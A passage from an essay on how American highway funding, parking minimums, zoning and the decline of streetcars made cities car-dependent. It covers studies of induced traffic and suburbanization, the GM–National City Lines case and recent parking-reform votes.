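| Only the differences in lanes that old maps predict | 1.03% |

The last method uses maps of exploration routes from 1835 to 1850, railways in 1898 and a 1947 plan for the interstates. Modern highways often follow these routes. Duranton and Turner used the maps to predict how many lanes each area would have, then compared its traffic with that prediction instead of the actual number of lanes. Explorers looking for a way from San Antonio to El Paso in 1849 were not responding to traffic in 1983. So if areas on such routes have more traffic today than otherwise similar areas, the likely reason is that they have more highway.

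The method works only if the old routes affect modern traffic solely through roads, once population and geography are taken into account. Used separately, the three maps give different estimates, with 1.10 for the 1947 plan, 1.03 for the railways and 0.75 for the exploration routes. The margin of error around the main estimate runs from about 0.8 to 1.25. Traffic clearly rises a great deal when highways expand, but "law" is a strong word for a one-for-one relationship measured this imprecisely.

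Duranton and Turner also worked out where the extra traffic comes from. Trucks and other commercial vehicles account for 19 to 29 per cent of it, more driving by existing households for 9 to 39 per cent, and people moving to the area for 5 to 21 per cent. Drivers switching from other roads account for 10 per cent at most. Together, these sources account for between a third and nearly all of the increase.

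More buses did not measurably reduce traffic either, presumably because other drivers filled the road space freed by people who switched to the bus. Duranton and Turner conclude that charging drivers to use busy roads is the main remedy left for congestion. New highways still benefit the people who make extra trips on them. But a highway department that promises to end traffic jams by adding lanes will probably fail, and can then point to the new jams as a reason to add more lanes.

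The financial loop was weaker than these figures may suggest. Interstates carry about 24 per cent of the traffic in built-up areas, so 10 per cent more interstate lanes would raise total driving, and with it fuel tax, by only about 2 per cent. Between 1983 and 2003, interstate lanes in the average metropolitan area grew by 12 per cent while traffic on them doubled, so new lanes account for roughly an eighth of the increase. Population growth and other changes account for the rest. Earmarking mattered because it sent the extra tax to roads regardless of what had caused the extra driving.

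### How highways emptied city centres

New roads also changed where people lived, which is harder to undo than a change in how often they drive. Between 1950 and 1990, the population of America's large metropolitan areas grew by 72 per cent, while that of their central cities, within their 1950 boundaries, fell by 17 per cent. *Did Highways Cause Suburbanization?* (Baum-Snow, 2007) estimates how much of this decline highways caused.

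Again, governments may have built highways to serve suburbs that were already growing. Baum-Snow dealt with this problem by using the 1947 interstate plan, which officials drew up mainly to connect distant cities and serve national defence. Some cities got more highways in the plan simply because they lay between other large cities. He counted the "rays" running from each city's centre to its suburbs, so a highway passing through the centre counted as two. He then compared population changes across 139 metropolitan areas, using only the part of highway construction that the plan could predict.

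Each ray, a stretch of highway running outward from the city centre, reduced the central city's population by about 9 per cent, so a highway through the city, which has two rays, reduced it by about 18 per cent. Baum-Snow calculates that without the interstates, central cities would have grown by 8 per cent instead of shrinking by 17 per cent. Highways account for about a third of the decline in central cities' populations relative to those of their metropolitan areas. Other researchers have found that crime, white residents' reactions to black newcomers and school desegregation also drove people to the suburbs.

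Weingroff reports that two leading figures behind the plan, Thomas MacDonald and Herbert Fairbank, were convinced that urban freeways would powerfully shape cities. If officials had routed highways towards cities that were about to spread out anyway, Baum-Snow's estimate would be too high, but his checks make this unlikely. The plan did not give more highways to cities that had grown quickly in the 1940s, although those cities did get more in practice. The plan also does not predict which central cities lost people between 1910 and 1950, before the highways existed.

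The study is less informative about why people left. Faster commuting let them buy more space further out, but employers also moved out, and residents and employers may have followed each other. Baum-Snow's later paper, *Urban Transport Expansions, Employment Decentralization, and the Spatial Scope of Agglomeration Economies* (2011), finds that highways moved homes outwards considerably more than they moved jobs.

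The effect also took decades to appear in full. Baum-Snow found that it was about half as large by 1970 as it was by 1990. A city that wanted to see what one freeway did before building another would have had to wait a generation. By then developers had built suburbs around the exits, often under zoning and parking rules written as if everyone drove, and closing the freeway would not have brought the residents back.

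### The freeway revolts

Some people could see the harm before a freeway was built, because the planned route ran through their homes. Urban freeways destroyed a great deal of housing, much of it in poorer districts. Residents organised against them in what became known as the freeway revolts. In 1959 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted against seven of the city's ten planned freeways. In Massachusetts, Governor Francis Sargent halted most new highway construction around Boston in 1970 and later cancelled the Inner Belt, an expressway that would have cut through several dense neighbourhoods.

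These campaigns succeeded mostly against roads that had not been built. Stopping a road at that stage wasted some planning and cleared land, but nobody had yet chosen a house or a job because of it. Refusing was still expensive, because a city that turned down an interstate also lost the 90 per cent of its cost that the federal government would have paid, and the money went to roads elsewhere.

The Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1973 let state and local officials give up a disputed urban interstate and receive an equivalent sum for public transport. That sum came from general revenue, but the act also let cities spend some of the Highway Trust Fund money meant for urban roads on buses and, a little later, on rail. Boston used its share to extend its subway and moved one line into the corridor that the state had cleared for an expressway. Portland, Oregon, put part of the money from its cancelled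 Mount Hood Freeway into its first light-rail line.

The act made it cheaper to refuse a road, which is probably why it worked where appeals to restraint had not. It did not end earmarking. It kept the 1934 penalty on states and changed only which cabinet secretary administered it. Oregon, where Portland swapped a freeway for a railway, still reserves fuel tax exclusively for roads under Section 3a of its constitution. The revolts also stopped only a small part of the national network. Baum-Snow notes that states had built virtually all of the 1947 plan by 1990.

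A law that President Reagan signed in January 1983 gave public transport a permanent share of the federal fuel tax. It raised the tax from four cents a gallon to nine and put one of those cents into a new transit account. By 1997 transit was getting 2.86 cents of an 18.4-cent tax, while highways got 15.44. This was an exception to the rule that fuel tax pays for highways, but it also gave transit agencies a reason to want people to keep buying gasoline.

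### When the tax no longer covered the cost

Congress set the federal gasoline tax at 18.4 cents a gallon in 1993 and has not changed it since. The tax does not rise with prices, so inflation has cut its value by more than half. Cars also go further on each gallon, so drivers pay less tax per mile. By 2008 the Highway Trust Fund was close to running out of money.

In September 2008 Congress moved $8 billion of general revenue into the fund rather than let spending fall to match the tax, and it kept making such transfers. By the end of 2021 they came to about $275 billion, including $118 billion under that year's infrastructure law. Earmarking was therefore not the only thing that kept road building going. People who do not drive now help pay for the highways through their other taxes, much as Butler had wanted in 1947.

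By this time the loop had already helped to build a network that tens of millions of people needed every day, and no Congress was going to let that network decay because a fund was empty. A rule can therefore help create a dependence that outlasts the rule. Abolishing the earmark today would give legislators more choice but would probably not reduce road spending very much.

### State dependence and the carmakers' rescue

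Governments had also come to depend on carmakers, so officials often helped the industry without being lobbied. This dependence is easiest to see in a recession. A new car is one of the first purchases households put off, as Mattioli and colleagues note, and large factories cope badly with a sudden fall in demand. Officials then have to choose between paying to keep the factories open and losing the jobs and tax revenue.

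In the autumn of 2008, the heads of General Motors (GM), Chrysler and Ford asked Congress for emergency loans. A rescue bill passed the House but failed in the Senate on 11 December. Eight days later, President George W. Bush, a Republican with a month left in office, offered GM and Chrysler $17.4 billion anyway, from a fund that Congress had created to rescue banks. The Obama administration put in much more and took both companies through bankruptcy in 2009. Afterwards, the US government owned about 61 per cent of GM, and the Italian carmaker Fiat controlled Chrysler.

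In all, the Treasury put about $80 billion into the two companies and their finance arms. By the end of 2014 it had recovered about $70 billion and lost a little over $9 billion. Both carmakers survived, though they closed plants and dropped many dealers. GM's old shareholders lost nearly everything.

The companies did lobby for the rescue, so it was not purely unsolicited. But their lobbying failed in the Senate, and President Bush helped them anyway though he had little to gain from them, as state dependence would predict. In a milder recession, with healthy banks, he might well have let them fail. A government that relied heavily on AI companies for growth, or feared what would happen if they could not repay the money they had borrowed for their data centres, could face a similar choice.

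The rescue protected particular carmakers more than driving itself. If GM had closed for good, Americans would have bought other makes and driven about as much. But a government that needs carmakers to survive also has a reason to keep people buying cars. In the summer of 2009, the federal government paid nearly $3 billion to people who traded in old cars for new ones, whereas a subsidy for train tickets would not have helped the car factories.

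## Parking rules, zoning and low-density suburbs

Drivers also need parking at each end of a trip, and American cities required the owners of new buildings to provide it. Shoup (2006), in *The Practice of Parking Requirements*, dates the first such rule to 1923, when Columbus, Ohio, began to require off-street parking for apartment houses. Unlike highways, which needed taxes, minimum parking requirements cost the city almost nothing, so councils seldom had to ask whether they were worth the money.

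### Where the ratios came from

Most parking requirements are ratios, and some are oddly specific. San Jose, California, required seven spaces per bowling lane, according to *Practice Parking Reform* (Zoning Practice, 2020) by Donald Shoup, the planning professor who became the best-known critic of these rules.

*The Trouble With Minimum Parking Requirements* (Shoup, 1999) found little research behind cities' parking requirements. When Richard Willson surveyed planning directors in 144 cities, they most often said that they checked what nearby cities required or consulted the handbooks of the Institute of Transportation Engineers. Copying nearby cities can repeat their mistakes. For the handbooks, engineers had counted the cars at each site at its busiest time and averaged the counts for each type of building, but half of the 101 published averages came from four or fewer surveys, and 22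 per cent came from just one.

At 18 fast-food restaurants, the engineers found between 3.55 and 15.92 parked cars per 1,000 square feet of floor. The size of the restaurant explained less than 4 per cent of this variation. The handbook nevertheless gave an average of 9.95 spaces per 1,000 square feet, and the median requirement in American cities was 10.

Most of the surveyed sites were in suburbs with free parking and little public transport. Suppose that 40 cars fill a shop's free car park at the busiest hour, but that only 25 would come if drivers had to pay. Engineers count 40 cars, and planners require 40 spaces. The next shop then has so many spaces that its owner cannot charge for them. Engineers who survey that shop also count 40 cars, and never observe that only 25 would come if drivers had to pay.

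Shoup argued that this circle increases driving as well as keeping parking free. Engineers counted car trips to places with free parking, highway planners built roads to carry that many trips, and city planners then limited density so that new buildings would not overload the roads. Free parking at home also encourages residents to own cars, and planners can cite the extra cars when they set the next parking requirement.

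The rules addressed a real problem. If street parking is free, customers of a shop without its own spaces park outside other people's houses. Shoup proposed charging just enough for street parking to keep about 15 per cent of the spaces empty, and spending the money in the same neighbourhood so that residents would support the charge.

### Four spaces per 1,000 square feet

An average parking space takes up about 330 square feet, including its share of the access aisles (Shoup, 2014, *The High Cost of Minimum Parking Requirements*). Los Angeles required four spaces per 1,000 square feet of shopping centre. A single-storey shop of 10,000 square feet would need 40 spaces, which take up 13,200 square feet. The building would cover only 43 per cent of the 23,200-square-foot plot.

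At any ratio above about three spaces per 1,000 square feet of floor, parking takes up more land than the single-storey building it serves. The difference is greater for taller buildings. A four-storey office with 100,000 square feet of floor stands on 25,000 square feet of land, but at four spaces per 1,000 it needs 132,000 square feet of surface parking, more than five times its own footprint. When every building needs a car park of this size, places that were once within walking distance of each other end up much farther apart.

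A developer can save land by building a garage, but in Los Angeles the required spaces added 67 per cent to the cost of a shopping centre if the garage was above ground and 93 per cent if it was underground. In New York, which required one space per 1,000 square feet, the increases were 14 and 18 per cent.

Drivers rarely pay this cost directly, since they park free on 99 per cent of American car trips. Property owners recover it through rents and prices, so someone who walks to a supermarket helps pay for the car park. The Zoning Practice article cites an estimate that parking requirements raise housing costs by 13 per cent for families without cars. Access Magazine's *The High Cost of Free Parking* reports that housing investment per acre in Oakland, California, fell by 18 per cent after the city began to require parking.

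Developers would build some parking anyway, so the rules are not responsible for all of this cost. Shoup's best evidence that they matter is a study by Cutter and Franco of 9,279 properties in Los Angeles County. Office buildings there had an average of 3.03 spaces per 1,000 square feet, and the rules required 3.02. This match alone could mean that planners had correctly guessed what developers wanted. But Cutter and Franco also found that at restaurants and similar businesses the last space cost $14,700 more than it added to the building's value, so a developer with a free choice would not have built it.

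### Single-use zoning and insured mortgages

Zoning codes divided cities into districts, often with houses in one and shops or offices in another. Many also set a minimum plot size for each house. Shoup observed that if Henry Ford had asked planners how to sell more cars, they might have suggested separating land uses, limiting density and requiring parking. Shoup did not think planners had meant to help the car industry.

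Low density makes public transport harder to run. If people will walk a quarter of a mile to a bus stop, each stop serves a circle of about 126 acres. That area holds about 2,500 homes at 20 to the acre, but only 500 at four to the acre. With a fifth as many potential passengers at each stop, the operator will probably run fewer buses. If the zoning code also bans shops in the area, residents have to leave it even to buy milk.

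The federal government made it easier to buy homes in such suburbs. Congress created the Federal Housing Administration in 1934 to insure mortgages. If a borrower stopped paying, the agency covered the lender's loss, so banks could lend more and on easier terms. Mattioli and colleagues describe research by Gonzalez, who argues that from the 1930s the agency favoured spacious single-family houses in the suburbs over housing in city centres. In his view, this stimulated the economy during the Depression because suburban households bought more cars, appliances and fuel.

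Other researchers treat sprawl as an unintended result of poorly designed policies, and Gonzalez's account of the motive is harder to establish than the bias. The subsidy was also easy to overlook. The historian Jan Logemann argues that tax credits and government-backed loans made suburban growth look like the sum of private choices, although public policy had changed what each choice cost.

### Why the pattern lasts

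Car fleets turn over fairly quickly. In 2009 the median American vehicle was 10.3 years old, so a rule for new vehicles could reach half the fleet in about ten years. If a city replaces 1 per cent of its buildings each year, a rule for new buildings would reach only about a tenth of them in that time.

Plots last even longer than buildings. When a house burns down, its owner usually rebuilds on the same plot, facing the same street. A developer who wants to replace a block of detached houses with flats above shops has to buy from several owners, any of whom can refuse. Homes and shops stay where they are even if Congress rewrites the highway budget, which it can do in a single session.

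Homeowners also have good reasons to resist change. Glaeser and Kahn (2003) point out in *Sprawl and Urban Growth* that local governments have an incentive to restrict new building because scarcity raises the value of existing houses. If towns near the centre do this, developers build further out. New flats may also increase competition for free street parking. Homeowners can therefore oppose new flats even if they don't particularly like cars.

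Suburban voters also defend the pattern in regional politics. Mattioli and colleagues cite studies of London, Toronto and San Francisco, where voters in car-dependent areas supported lower subsidies for public transport and more street space for cars. Living in a suburb may have changed these voters' opinions, or they may already have held them when they moved there. Either way, they would probably oppose a politician who wanted to remove a traffic lane.

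Households also acquire cars more readily than they give them up. Dargay (2001), in *The effect of income on car ownership*, found evidence that families respond less strongly to a fall in income than to a rise. Economists call this hysteresis, an effect that persists after its cause has gone. Suppose that a rise in income leads six families in a hundred to buy a car, but an equal fall leads only three to give one up. Those hundred families then own three more cars than they did before, at the same income.

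Habit may be one reason car use is hard to reverse. *The effect of prices and income on car travel in the UK* (Dargay, 2007) suggests that people may acquire habits of consumption more readily than they abandon them. Housing may be another reason. Domarchi and Cherchi (2023) list the birth of a child and a child leaving home among the events likely to change how many cars a household needs. But a couple who buy a car when their first child is born may also move to a suburb, and they may still need the car after the child leaves home because the shops are two miles away.

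Even so, many households do give up a car. In a British panel survey, 7.6 per cent of households reduced the number of cars they owned in a typical year, and 8.2 per cent increased it. Because so many households change the number of cars they own each year, a city could reduce car ownership gradually, provided those who give up a car can still get to work and to the shops.

### Whether cars and incomes explain the suburbs

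The economists Glaeser and Kahn think cars would have caused low-density suburbs even without the planners whom critics blame for them. A streetcar passenger in 1900 still had to walk at both ends of the trip, so homes and shops clustered around the stops. Cars removed that walk, and trucks let employers move away from ports and railway depots. In 2000 the median commute took 24 minutes for people who drove alone and 48 minutes for those who used public transport. Rising incomes let more families afford both a car and a larger plot.

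Glaeser and Kahn also argue that most people gained from sprawl. The median home was 1,950 square feet in the suburbs of Washington, D.C., compared with 820 in Manhattan. They say the main losers are people who cannot afford a car.

They doubt that policy was decisive in causing sprawl, because both rich and poor American cities sprawled, and Houston did so without zoning. They estimate that the government subsidy for highways was about $40 billion in 2000, no more than 5 per cent of what Americans spent on car travel.

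That 5 per cent leaves out parking. Shoup estimated in 1999 that the country's parking spaces were probably worth more than all its vehicles. His estimate is rough because he had to assume four spaces for every vehicle. Developers would also have built many of those spaces even if no rule had required them. Still, leaving out parking clearly understates how much other people pay towards driving. Houston is also a weaker example than it looks, because the city had no zoning but did require off-street parking.

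Other rich countries offer a better test, because their residents could buy much the same cars under different rules. Between 1970 and 1993, car travel grew faster in France, West Germany, Britain and Japan than in the United States, so the car's appeal did not depend on American zoning. But policy also mattered. In Glaeser and Kahn's own comparison of 70 cities worldwide, which allowed for national income, countries with higher fuel taxes had fewer cars, and cities with fewer cars were denser.

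Sprawl could also cause low fuel taxes, since people who drive everywhere tend to vote against them. Glaeser and Kahn therefore predicted each country's fuel tax from the origins of its legal system, which are older than the car. Countries with French-style civil law tend to tax fuel more heavily, and the link between fuel taxes and sprawl held when the researchers used the predicted taxes. These countries also tend to regulate more in general, perhaps including land use, so the test cannot separate the effect of fuel taxes from that of planning rules. The result is still evidence that governments influenced how far their cities spread.

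*Car ownership, travel and land use* (Giuliano and Dargay, 2006) partly supports both sides. It traces the gap in travel between Americans and the British to demographics, incomes, the cost of cars and the supply of transport. Governments have little control over demographics but a good deal over fuel taxes and bus services. The OECD's *Transport Strategies for Net‑Zero Systems by Design* goes further and treats the decision to drive as largely a result of how governments have designed streets and cities. This view understates how much people everywhere wanted cars once they could afford them.

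Cities would have spread out under almost any rules, but American rules probably made them spread further and left residents with fewer ways to manage without a car. Density limits can also keep suburbs from changing later, even where they did little to cause sprawl. If families now want flats near a station, a code that allows only detached houses stops developers from building them.

### Repealing the minimums

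In 2017 Buffalo, New York, abolished its minimum parking requirements. In *Repealing minimum parking requirements in Buffalo*, Hess found strong support for the repeal and little opposition, and concluded that repeal is easiest where cities need the requirements least. Repeal might meet more opposition in a newer suburb with few buses.

University at Buffalo's *What happens when there are fewer spaces to park?* (2025) describes a 2021 study by Hess, which found that about half of the developments built in Buffalo after the repeal had fewer parking spaces than the old code required. The rest had at least as many as the old minimum. Another study found that nearly 70 per cent of the housing built there after 2017 would have been illegal under the old rules, though some developers might have obtained exemptions. The rules had evidently been forcing many developers to build more parking than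 they wanted. These figures do not show whether residents went on to own fewer cars.

Hundreds of American municipalities no longer require parking with new housing (MilNeil, 2026, *Boston City Council Votes to End Expensive Off-Street Parking Mandates*). Since 1 June 2026, Illinois has barred its municipalities from requiring parking near rail stations and most bus routes. Montero, who campaigns for repeal, calculates that the ban covers 84 per cent of Chicago's land and 96 per cent of its residents (2026, *Illinois already killed parking mandates. Chicago should finish the job*).

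Votes to end parking minimums are sometimes close. Bloomington, Indiana, ended its minimums in September 2026 by five votes to three, despite warnings about parking and redevelopment (Askins, *Bloomington council approves citywide zoning changes 5–3, eliminates minimums for motor-vehicle parking*, 2026). Boston's council voted eight to four in November to end them for new housing (Dorchester Reporter, *City council votes 8-4 to eliminate off-street parking requirement for new housing*, 2026), but the city's Zoning Commission still has to approve the change.

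Repealing parking minimums lets developers build less parking but does not require them to. When Los Angeles took a step towards repeal in 2025, Linton expected developers to keep building parking (*L.A. Council Committee Approves Step toward Eliminating Parking Requirements*, 2025). Culver City, a small city next to Los Angeles, went further by setting maximums for new developments in November 2026, four years after ending its minimums (Sharp, *Culver City adopts parking maximums for new development*, 2026).

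Existing car parks may be the easiest part of the suburbs to change. Shoup pointed out that a large car park usually has one owner, needs no demolition and is already close to jobs and shops, so a developer could build flats around its edges. The detached houses nearby are harder to replace because they have many owners and are mostly still in good condition. Their residents will still need somewhere to park long after the council repeals the parking rule.

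## The closing of the streetcar lines

Parking rules and low density left people in newer suburbs with few ways to manage without a car. In older neighbourhoods, homes and shops stood close to streetcar stops, and residents came to need cars as the lines closed. A working streetcar line is a fallback, a way of doing the job without the newer technology. A fallback can disappear without anyone deciding to give it up, just as people can lose a skill when they stop practising it.

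### The network at its peak

By the First World War, nearly all American towns of more than 10,000 people had a streetcar system, according to *General Motors and the Demise of Streetcars* (Slater, 1997). The Federal Electric Railways Commission (1920), which President Wilson appointed to investigate the industry's troubles, found that the industry employed nearly 295,000 people in 1917. About 80 million Americans, roughly three-quarters of the population, lived within easy reach of a line.

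The length of streetcar track peaked in 1917, when companies could no longer find investors to pay for more. Ridership peaked in 1920 at 13.8 billion trips, about 130 for every American, and fell to 11.8 billion by 1929. Small cities switched to buses first. Of the cities with public transport, 10 per cent had only buses in 1924, 20 per cent in 1929 and 50 per cent in 1937. Buses overtook streetcars nationally in the 1940s. By the end of the 1960s, nearly all the cities that still had streetcars ran part of the route through a tunnel.

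### Why the companies failed

Streetcar companies were in serious trouble before most families had a car. By May 1919, courts had put 62 of them into receivership, a form of bankruptcy, and another 56 followed over the next 13 months.

Most streetcar companies operated under a franchise, a contract that let them lay tracks in a city's streets and usually fixed the fare at five cents. Company promoters had liked this arrangement, and when cities asked for lower fares in good years, the companies held them to the contract and won in court. Then wartime inflation raised the price of copper, steel and coal, and hourly wages rose from about 31.5 cents to between 38 and 48. The industry's net income fell from $56 million in 1917 to $20 million in 1918.

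The fixed fare explains this crisis better than it explains the later decline. By July 1920, more than 500 cities had allowed increases, and 69 had ten-cent fares. But nearly all companies still charged the same for a short trip as for a long one, so short trips subsidized long ones. Competitors could therefore take the most profitable passengers. In Bridgeport, Connecticut, jitneys (private cars that carried passengers along streetcar routes, usually for a nickel) took about half of the passengers near the city centre and none of those going furthest out.

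Franchises also made companies pave and maintain the part of the street their tracks ran along. Together with other taxes, this cost them about half a cent of every five-cent fare. Jitneys and private cars drove on the same paving for free, and the companies also cleared the snow from it.

Cars also slowed the streetcars. The new traffic rules moved pedestrians out of the roadway but let cars drive on the tracks, and the Federal Electric Railways Commission urged cities to keep the tracks clear of traffic and parked cars. Delays were expensive because crews were paid by the hour. If a round trip takes 60 minutes and a streetcar leaves every ten minutes, the company needs six streetcars and six crews. If traffic stretches the trip to 80 minutes, the company needs eight of each to keep a streetcar leaving every ten minutes, and passengers still get a slower ride.

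The commission did not expect private cars to become the main threat to streetcars. It called them "less important than human legs" as competitors, and thought it un-American to restrict them to protect streetcars. The number of cars in the country nearly tripled over the next nine years.

### The cheaper bus

Cities protected the streetcars from their first motorised competitors, the jitneys. About 62,000 licensed jitneys were running at the peak in 1915, but by the end of 1916 rules on insurance and working hours had cut the number to 6,000. New Jersey was more lenient. By 1922 it had 27 per cent of the country's buses but only 3 per cent of its people, which suggests that buses would have spread sooner elsewhere if regulators had let them.

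In 1915 a streetcar was much cheaper to run than a bus. Better tyres, engines and transmissions then made buses cheaper to run, and by 1936 *Fortune* magazine put the cost of running a large bus at about four-fifths of a streetcar's. Buses needed no rails or overhead wires, and they could pull in to the kerb instead of letting passengers off in the middle of the street.

Streetcar companies had already paid for their track, so they had a reason to keep using it while it lasted. But when rails or wires wore out, or the city demanded new paving, they had to compare the price of renewal with the price of a few buses. Slater finds that they often switched to buses at that point. Piecemeal renewal helps to keep places car-dependent, but it gave streetcar companies with falling revenue a chance to give up streetcars.

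Slater argues that the bus, not the family car, caused the first fall in streetcar ridership. His evidence is that combined ridership on streetcars and buses kept growing until 1926. The national totals partly support him. Between 1920 and 1929, annual streetcar trips fell by 2 billion while annual bus trips rose by about 2.6 billion. But the population also grew, and the average American took about 9 per cent fewer trips by public transport in 1929 than in 1920.

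### The service spiral

When some riders leave a line, the service usually gets worse for those who stay. Suppose a line carries 200 riders an hour at five cents each, and every run costs the company $1. Fares from 20 riders pay for a run, so the company sends out ten streetcars an hour, six minutes apart, and the average wait is three minutes. For each minute added to the average wait, the line loses ten riders an hour.

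Then some riders buy cars. The company runs fewer streetcars to match its lower income, the wait gets longer, more riders leave, and the company cuts service again. The table shows how many riders an hour remain if 60 or 80 people buy cars.

| Number of timetable cuts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 riders buy cars | 140 | 127 | 123 | 121 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
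| 80 riders buy cars | 120 | 100 | 90 | 83 | 73 | 62 | 36 | 0 |

If 60 riders buy cars, the line settles at 120 riders an hour, with a streetcar every ten minutes. If 80 do, it keeps losing riders until it closes. The tipping point is about 75. The collapse speeds up towards the end because each cancelled run lengthens the wait more when few are left. Going from ten streetcars an hour to nine adds 20 seconds to the average wait, but going from three to two adds five minutes.

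Only 80 of the 200 riders wanted a car. The other 120 were content with the streetcar, and they lose it anyway. Those who can afford a car will probably buy one, and the rest will have to walk, get lifts or travel less. Everyone in the example, including the company, behaves reasonably.

A city could stop this collapse cheaply if it acted early. With 120 riders, ten runs an hour cost $10 and bring in $6, so a subsidy of $4 an hour would keep the original timetable and all 120 riders. The company could also save the service by replacing the streetcars with cheaper buses. If each run cost 80 cents, the line would settle at about 104 riders an hour, so closing the streetcar line would keep public transport on the street.

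Real companies also had to pay for track and wires, no matter how few people rode. Slater compares a busy line, where full streetcars came every three minutes, to a quiet one, where they came every 15 minutes and were a third full. The quiet line had a fifth as many streetcars and a third as many people in each, so its fixed costs per passenger were 15 times as high.

*Kennedy, 60 Minutes, and Roger Rabbit* (Bianco, 1998) describes a decline with several features of this spiral. Most of the loss in ridership came outside the rush hour, as families used cars for outings and as shops and entertainment moved away from city centres. Companies therefore needed nearly as many vehicles and crews for the rush hour but earned less from them during the rest of the day. Regulators often stopped them from dropping unprofitable routes, and many companies had to extend service to new suburbs while their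 total ridership was falling. Service got worse through neglect as well as cuts, and by 1935 most American streetcars were at least 25 years old.

This history fits the spiral but cannot show how strong the spiral was. Some riders left because the streetcars were slow and shabby, while others would have bought a car however good the service was.

### General Motors and National City Lines

Many Americans have heard a simpler explanation, that GM destroyed the streetcars. Its best-known source is *American Ground Transport*, a report by the antitrust lawyer Bradford Snell that a Senate subcommittee published with its hearings in 1974. Snell argued that GM had replaced streetcars with unattractive buses so that passengers would give up public transport and buy cars. He blamed GM and the company National City Lines for destroying more than 100 electric rail systems in 45 cities. The mayors of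 San Francisco and Los Angeles supported him, and the 1988 film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit* has a similar plot.

There was a conspiracy involving National City Lines and its suppliers. The company grew out of a business that started with two second-hand buses in Minnesota in 1920. In 1938 it decided to buy transit systems in cities where it thought streetcars were no longer practical, and replace them with buses. It lacked the money, so it turned to its suppliers. GM, Mack, Firestone, Phillips Petroleum and Standard Oil of California paid more than $9 million for shares in the company and a sister company, which was above the market price. In return, they got ten-year contracts to supply all the buses, tyres and fuel. The contracts also barred the transit companies from buying new equipment that ran on anything except gasoline, though a later change allowed diesel. By 1947 the group owned or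 controlled 46 systems in 45 cities.

That year a federal grand jury indicted the companies on two counts. The first was conspiring to gain control of transit companies and shut out competing suppliers, and the second was conspiring to monopolise the sale of buses, fuel and tyres to the companies that National City Lines controlled. In 1949 the trial jury acquitted them on the first count and convicted them on the second. The court fined GM $5,000 and its treasurer $1. In 1951 an appeal court upheld the conviction (*United States v. National City Lines*, opinion by Judge Lindley).

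Neither the conviction nor the acquittal settles whether Snell was right, because neither count was about destroying streetcars and the jury never had to decide why GM wanted to sell buses. American Heritage's *Streetcar Conspiracy* defends Snell on the ground that the Justice Department officials he interviewed had no doubt that GM and its partners meant to destroy the street railways. Their opinion deserves some weight, but they had prosecuted GM.

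Slater, a Honolulu businessman who wrote about public transport, replied to Snell mainly by citing dates. Ridership had been falling for 16 years by the time National City Lines became a holding company in 1936, and GM did not invest in it until 1939. By then, half of the cities with public transport had no streetcars. GM had backed an earlier holding company from 1932, but that company began with three small cities. British operators abandoned 57 street railways by 1939 without GM's involvement, and Honolulu replaced its streetcars with buses from another manufacturer.

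Los Angeles was Snell's main example, but his account is weakest there. A National City Lines subsidiary bought one of the city's two streetcar systems in 1944 and closed many of its routes. Neither GM nor its affiliates ever owned the other system, the Pacific Electric, and a public transit authority closed its last line in 1961.

Slater is less convincing when he treats the bus as simply the better product. He reports that ridership on ten New York routes rose by 62 per cent in the year after buses replaced the streetcars. But the passengers were comparing new buses with old streetcars. By 1935 American companies could buy a fast, comfortable new streetcar, and electric buses that drew power from overhead wires had been running in Salt Lake City since 1928. The National City Lines contracts ruled out buying either. Cudahy (1998), in *General Motors and Mass Transit...Again*, replied to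 Slater that public policy as well as economics had caused the switch to buses.

Bianco describes a middle position that the transit analyst David Jones developed. Few operators trusted the diesel bus, and only seven were willing to try it in its first year, so GM paid to create customers who could not buy anything else. On this view, GM wanted to beat other kinds of public transport, and the main loss was the electric bus on routes where it might have been cheaper.

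Jones's explanation fits the contracts and the dates best. Most American streetcar lines would have closed anyway, but GM and its partners probably hastened the closings in some of those 45 cities, and they narrowed the choice of replacements.

### The price of one line

Pacific Electric streetcars ran up Van Nuys Boulevard to Sherman Way in the San Fernando Valley, part of Los Angeles. When the company proposed closing the line in 1949, a city councilman warned that the valley would suffer something "akin to partial isolation" (Los Angeles Times, *Red Car Memorial*). The last streetcar ran on 29 December 1952 (Salvano, *December 29*).

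On 19 October 2026, the Los Angeles transit agency broke ground on a light-rail line along the same boulevard. MyNewsLA's *Metro Breaks Ground on East San Fernando Valley Light Rail Transit Project* (2026) puts the cost at nearly $4 billion for 6.7 miles, or about $600 million a mile. The new line follows the old one only at its southern end, then continues north. It is scheduled to open in October 2031, although Streetsblog LA's *Metro May 2026 Board Updates* (2026) forecast 2032.

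The East San Fernando Valley light rail line in Los Angeles takes about five years to build from the groundbreaking, but the whole process takes much longer. The agency's board approved a study of the alternatives in 2011, according to LA Metro's *Monthly Project Status Report* (2026), and crews began moving utilities in December 2022. Mass Transit's *L.A. Metro Board Approves Light Rail for East San Fernando Valley* describes an earlier plan for a 9.2-mile line costing $1.3 billion, with trains running by 2027. The price per mile has since more than quadrupled.

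The $4 billion overstates what the city lost in 1952, because it also covers features the old line lacked, such as wheelchair-accessible stations. Keeping the streetcars would also have meant renewing the track several times and probably covering decades of losses. But a city that keeps a line open can spread those costs over time and stop at any point, while a city that rebuilds one has to raise most of the money before anyone can ride.

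Neighbouring Orange County is building a cheaper line, at $649 million for 4.1 miles, or about $160 million a mile. A little over a mile of the route uses land where Pacific Electric tracks once ran. Even so, construction began in 2018 and the line was not expected to open until spring 2026, according to Streetsblog California's *First OC Streetcar Arrives* (2025).

About 19 per cent of households along the Van Nuys route have no car, compared with 8 per cent in Los Angeles County as a whole. Buses replaced the streetcars there, so people without cars still had some public transport, but the route will have gone nearly 80 years without trains when rail service returns.

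## Cities that cut car use

Los Angeles is building a railway where it once had a streetcar line, a very expensive way to give people an alternative to driving. Other cities have restricted driving or charged for it. This was politically hard because drivers had to give up something they already had. The freeway revolts mostly stopped roads that nobody used yet, and repealing parking minimums affects only new buildings. Groningen, Stockholm and New York all managed to restrict or charge for driving, and traffic in their centres fell quickly, but none of them reversed its suburban growth or persuaded most drivers to sell their cars.

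### Groningen's four sectors

In the 1960s, Dutch cities were making room for cars, much as American cities had. By the early 1970s, traffic was killing more than 3,000 people a year in a country of 13 million, and in 1971 more than 400 of the dead were children. Parents and cyclists blocked streets in protest, and one campaign group called itself Stop de Kindermoord, or "Stop the Child Murder". In the autumn of 1973, Arab oil producers cut off supplies to the Netherlands, and for about two months the government banned most driving on Sundays.

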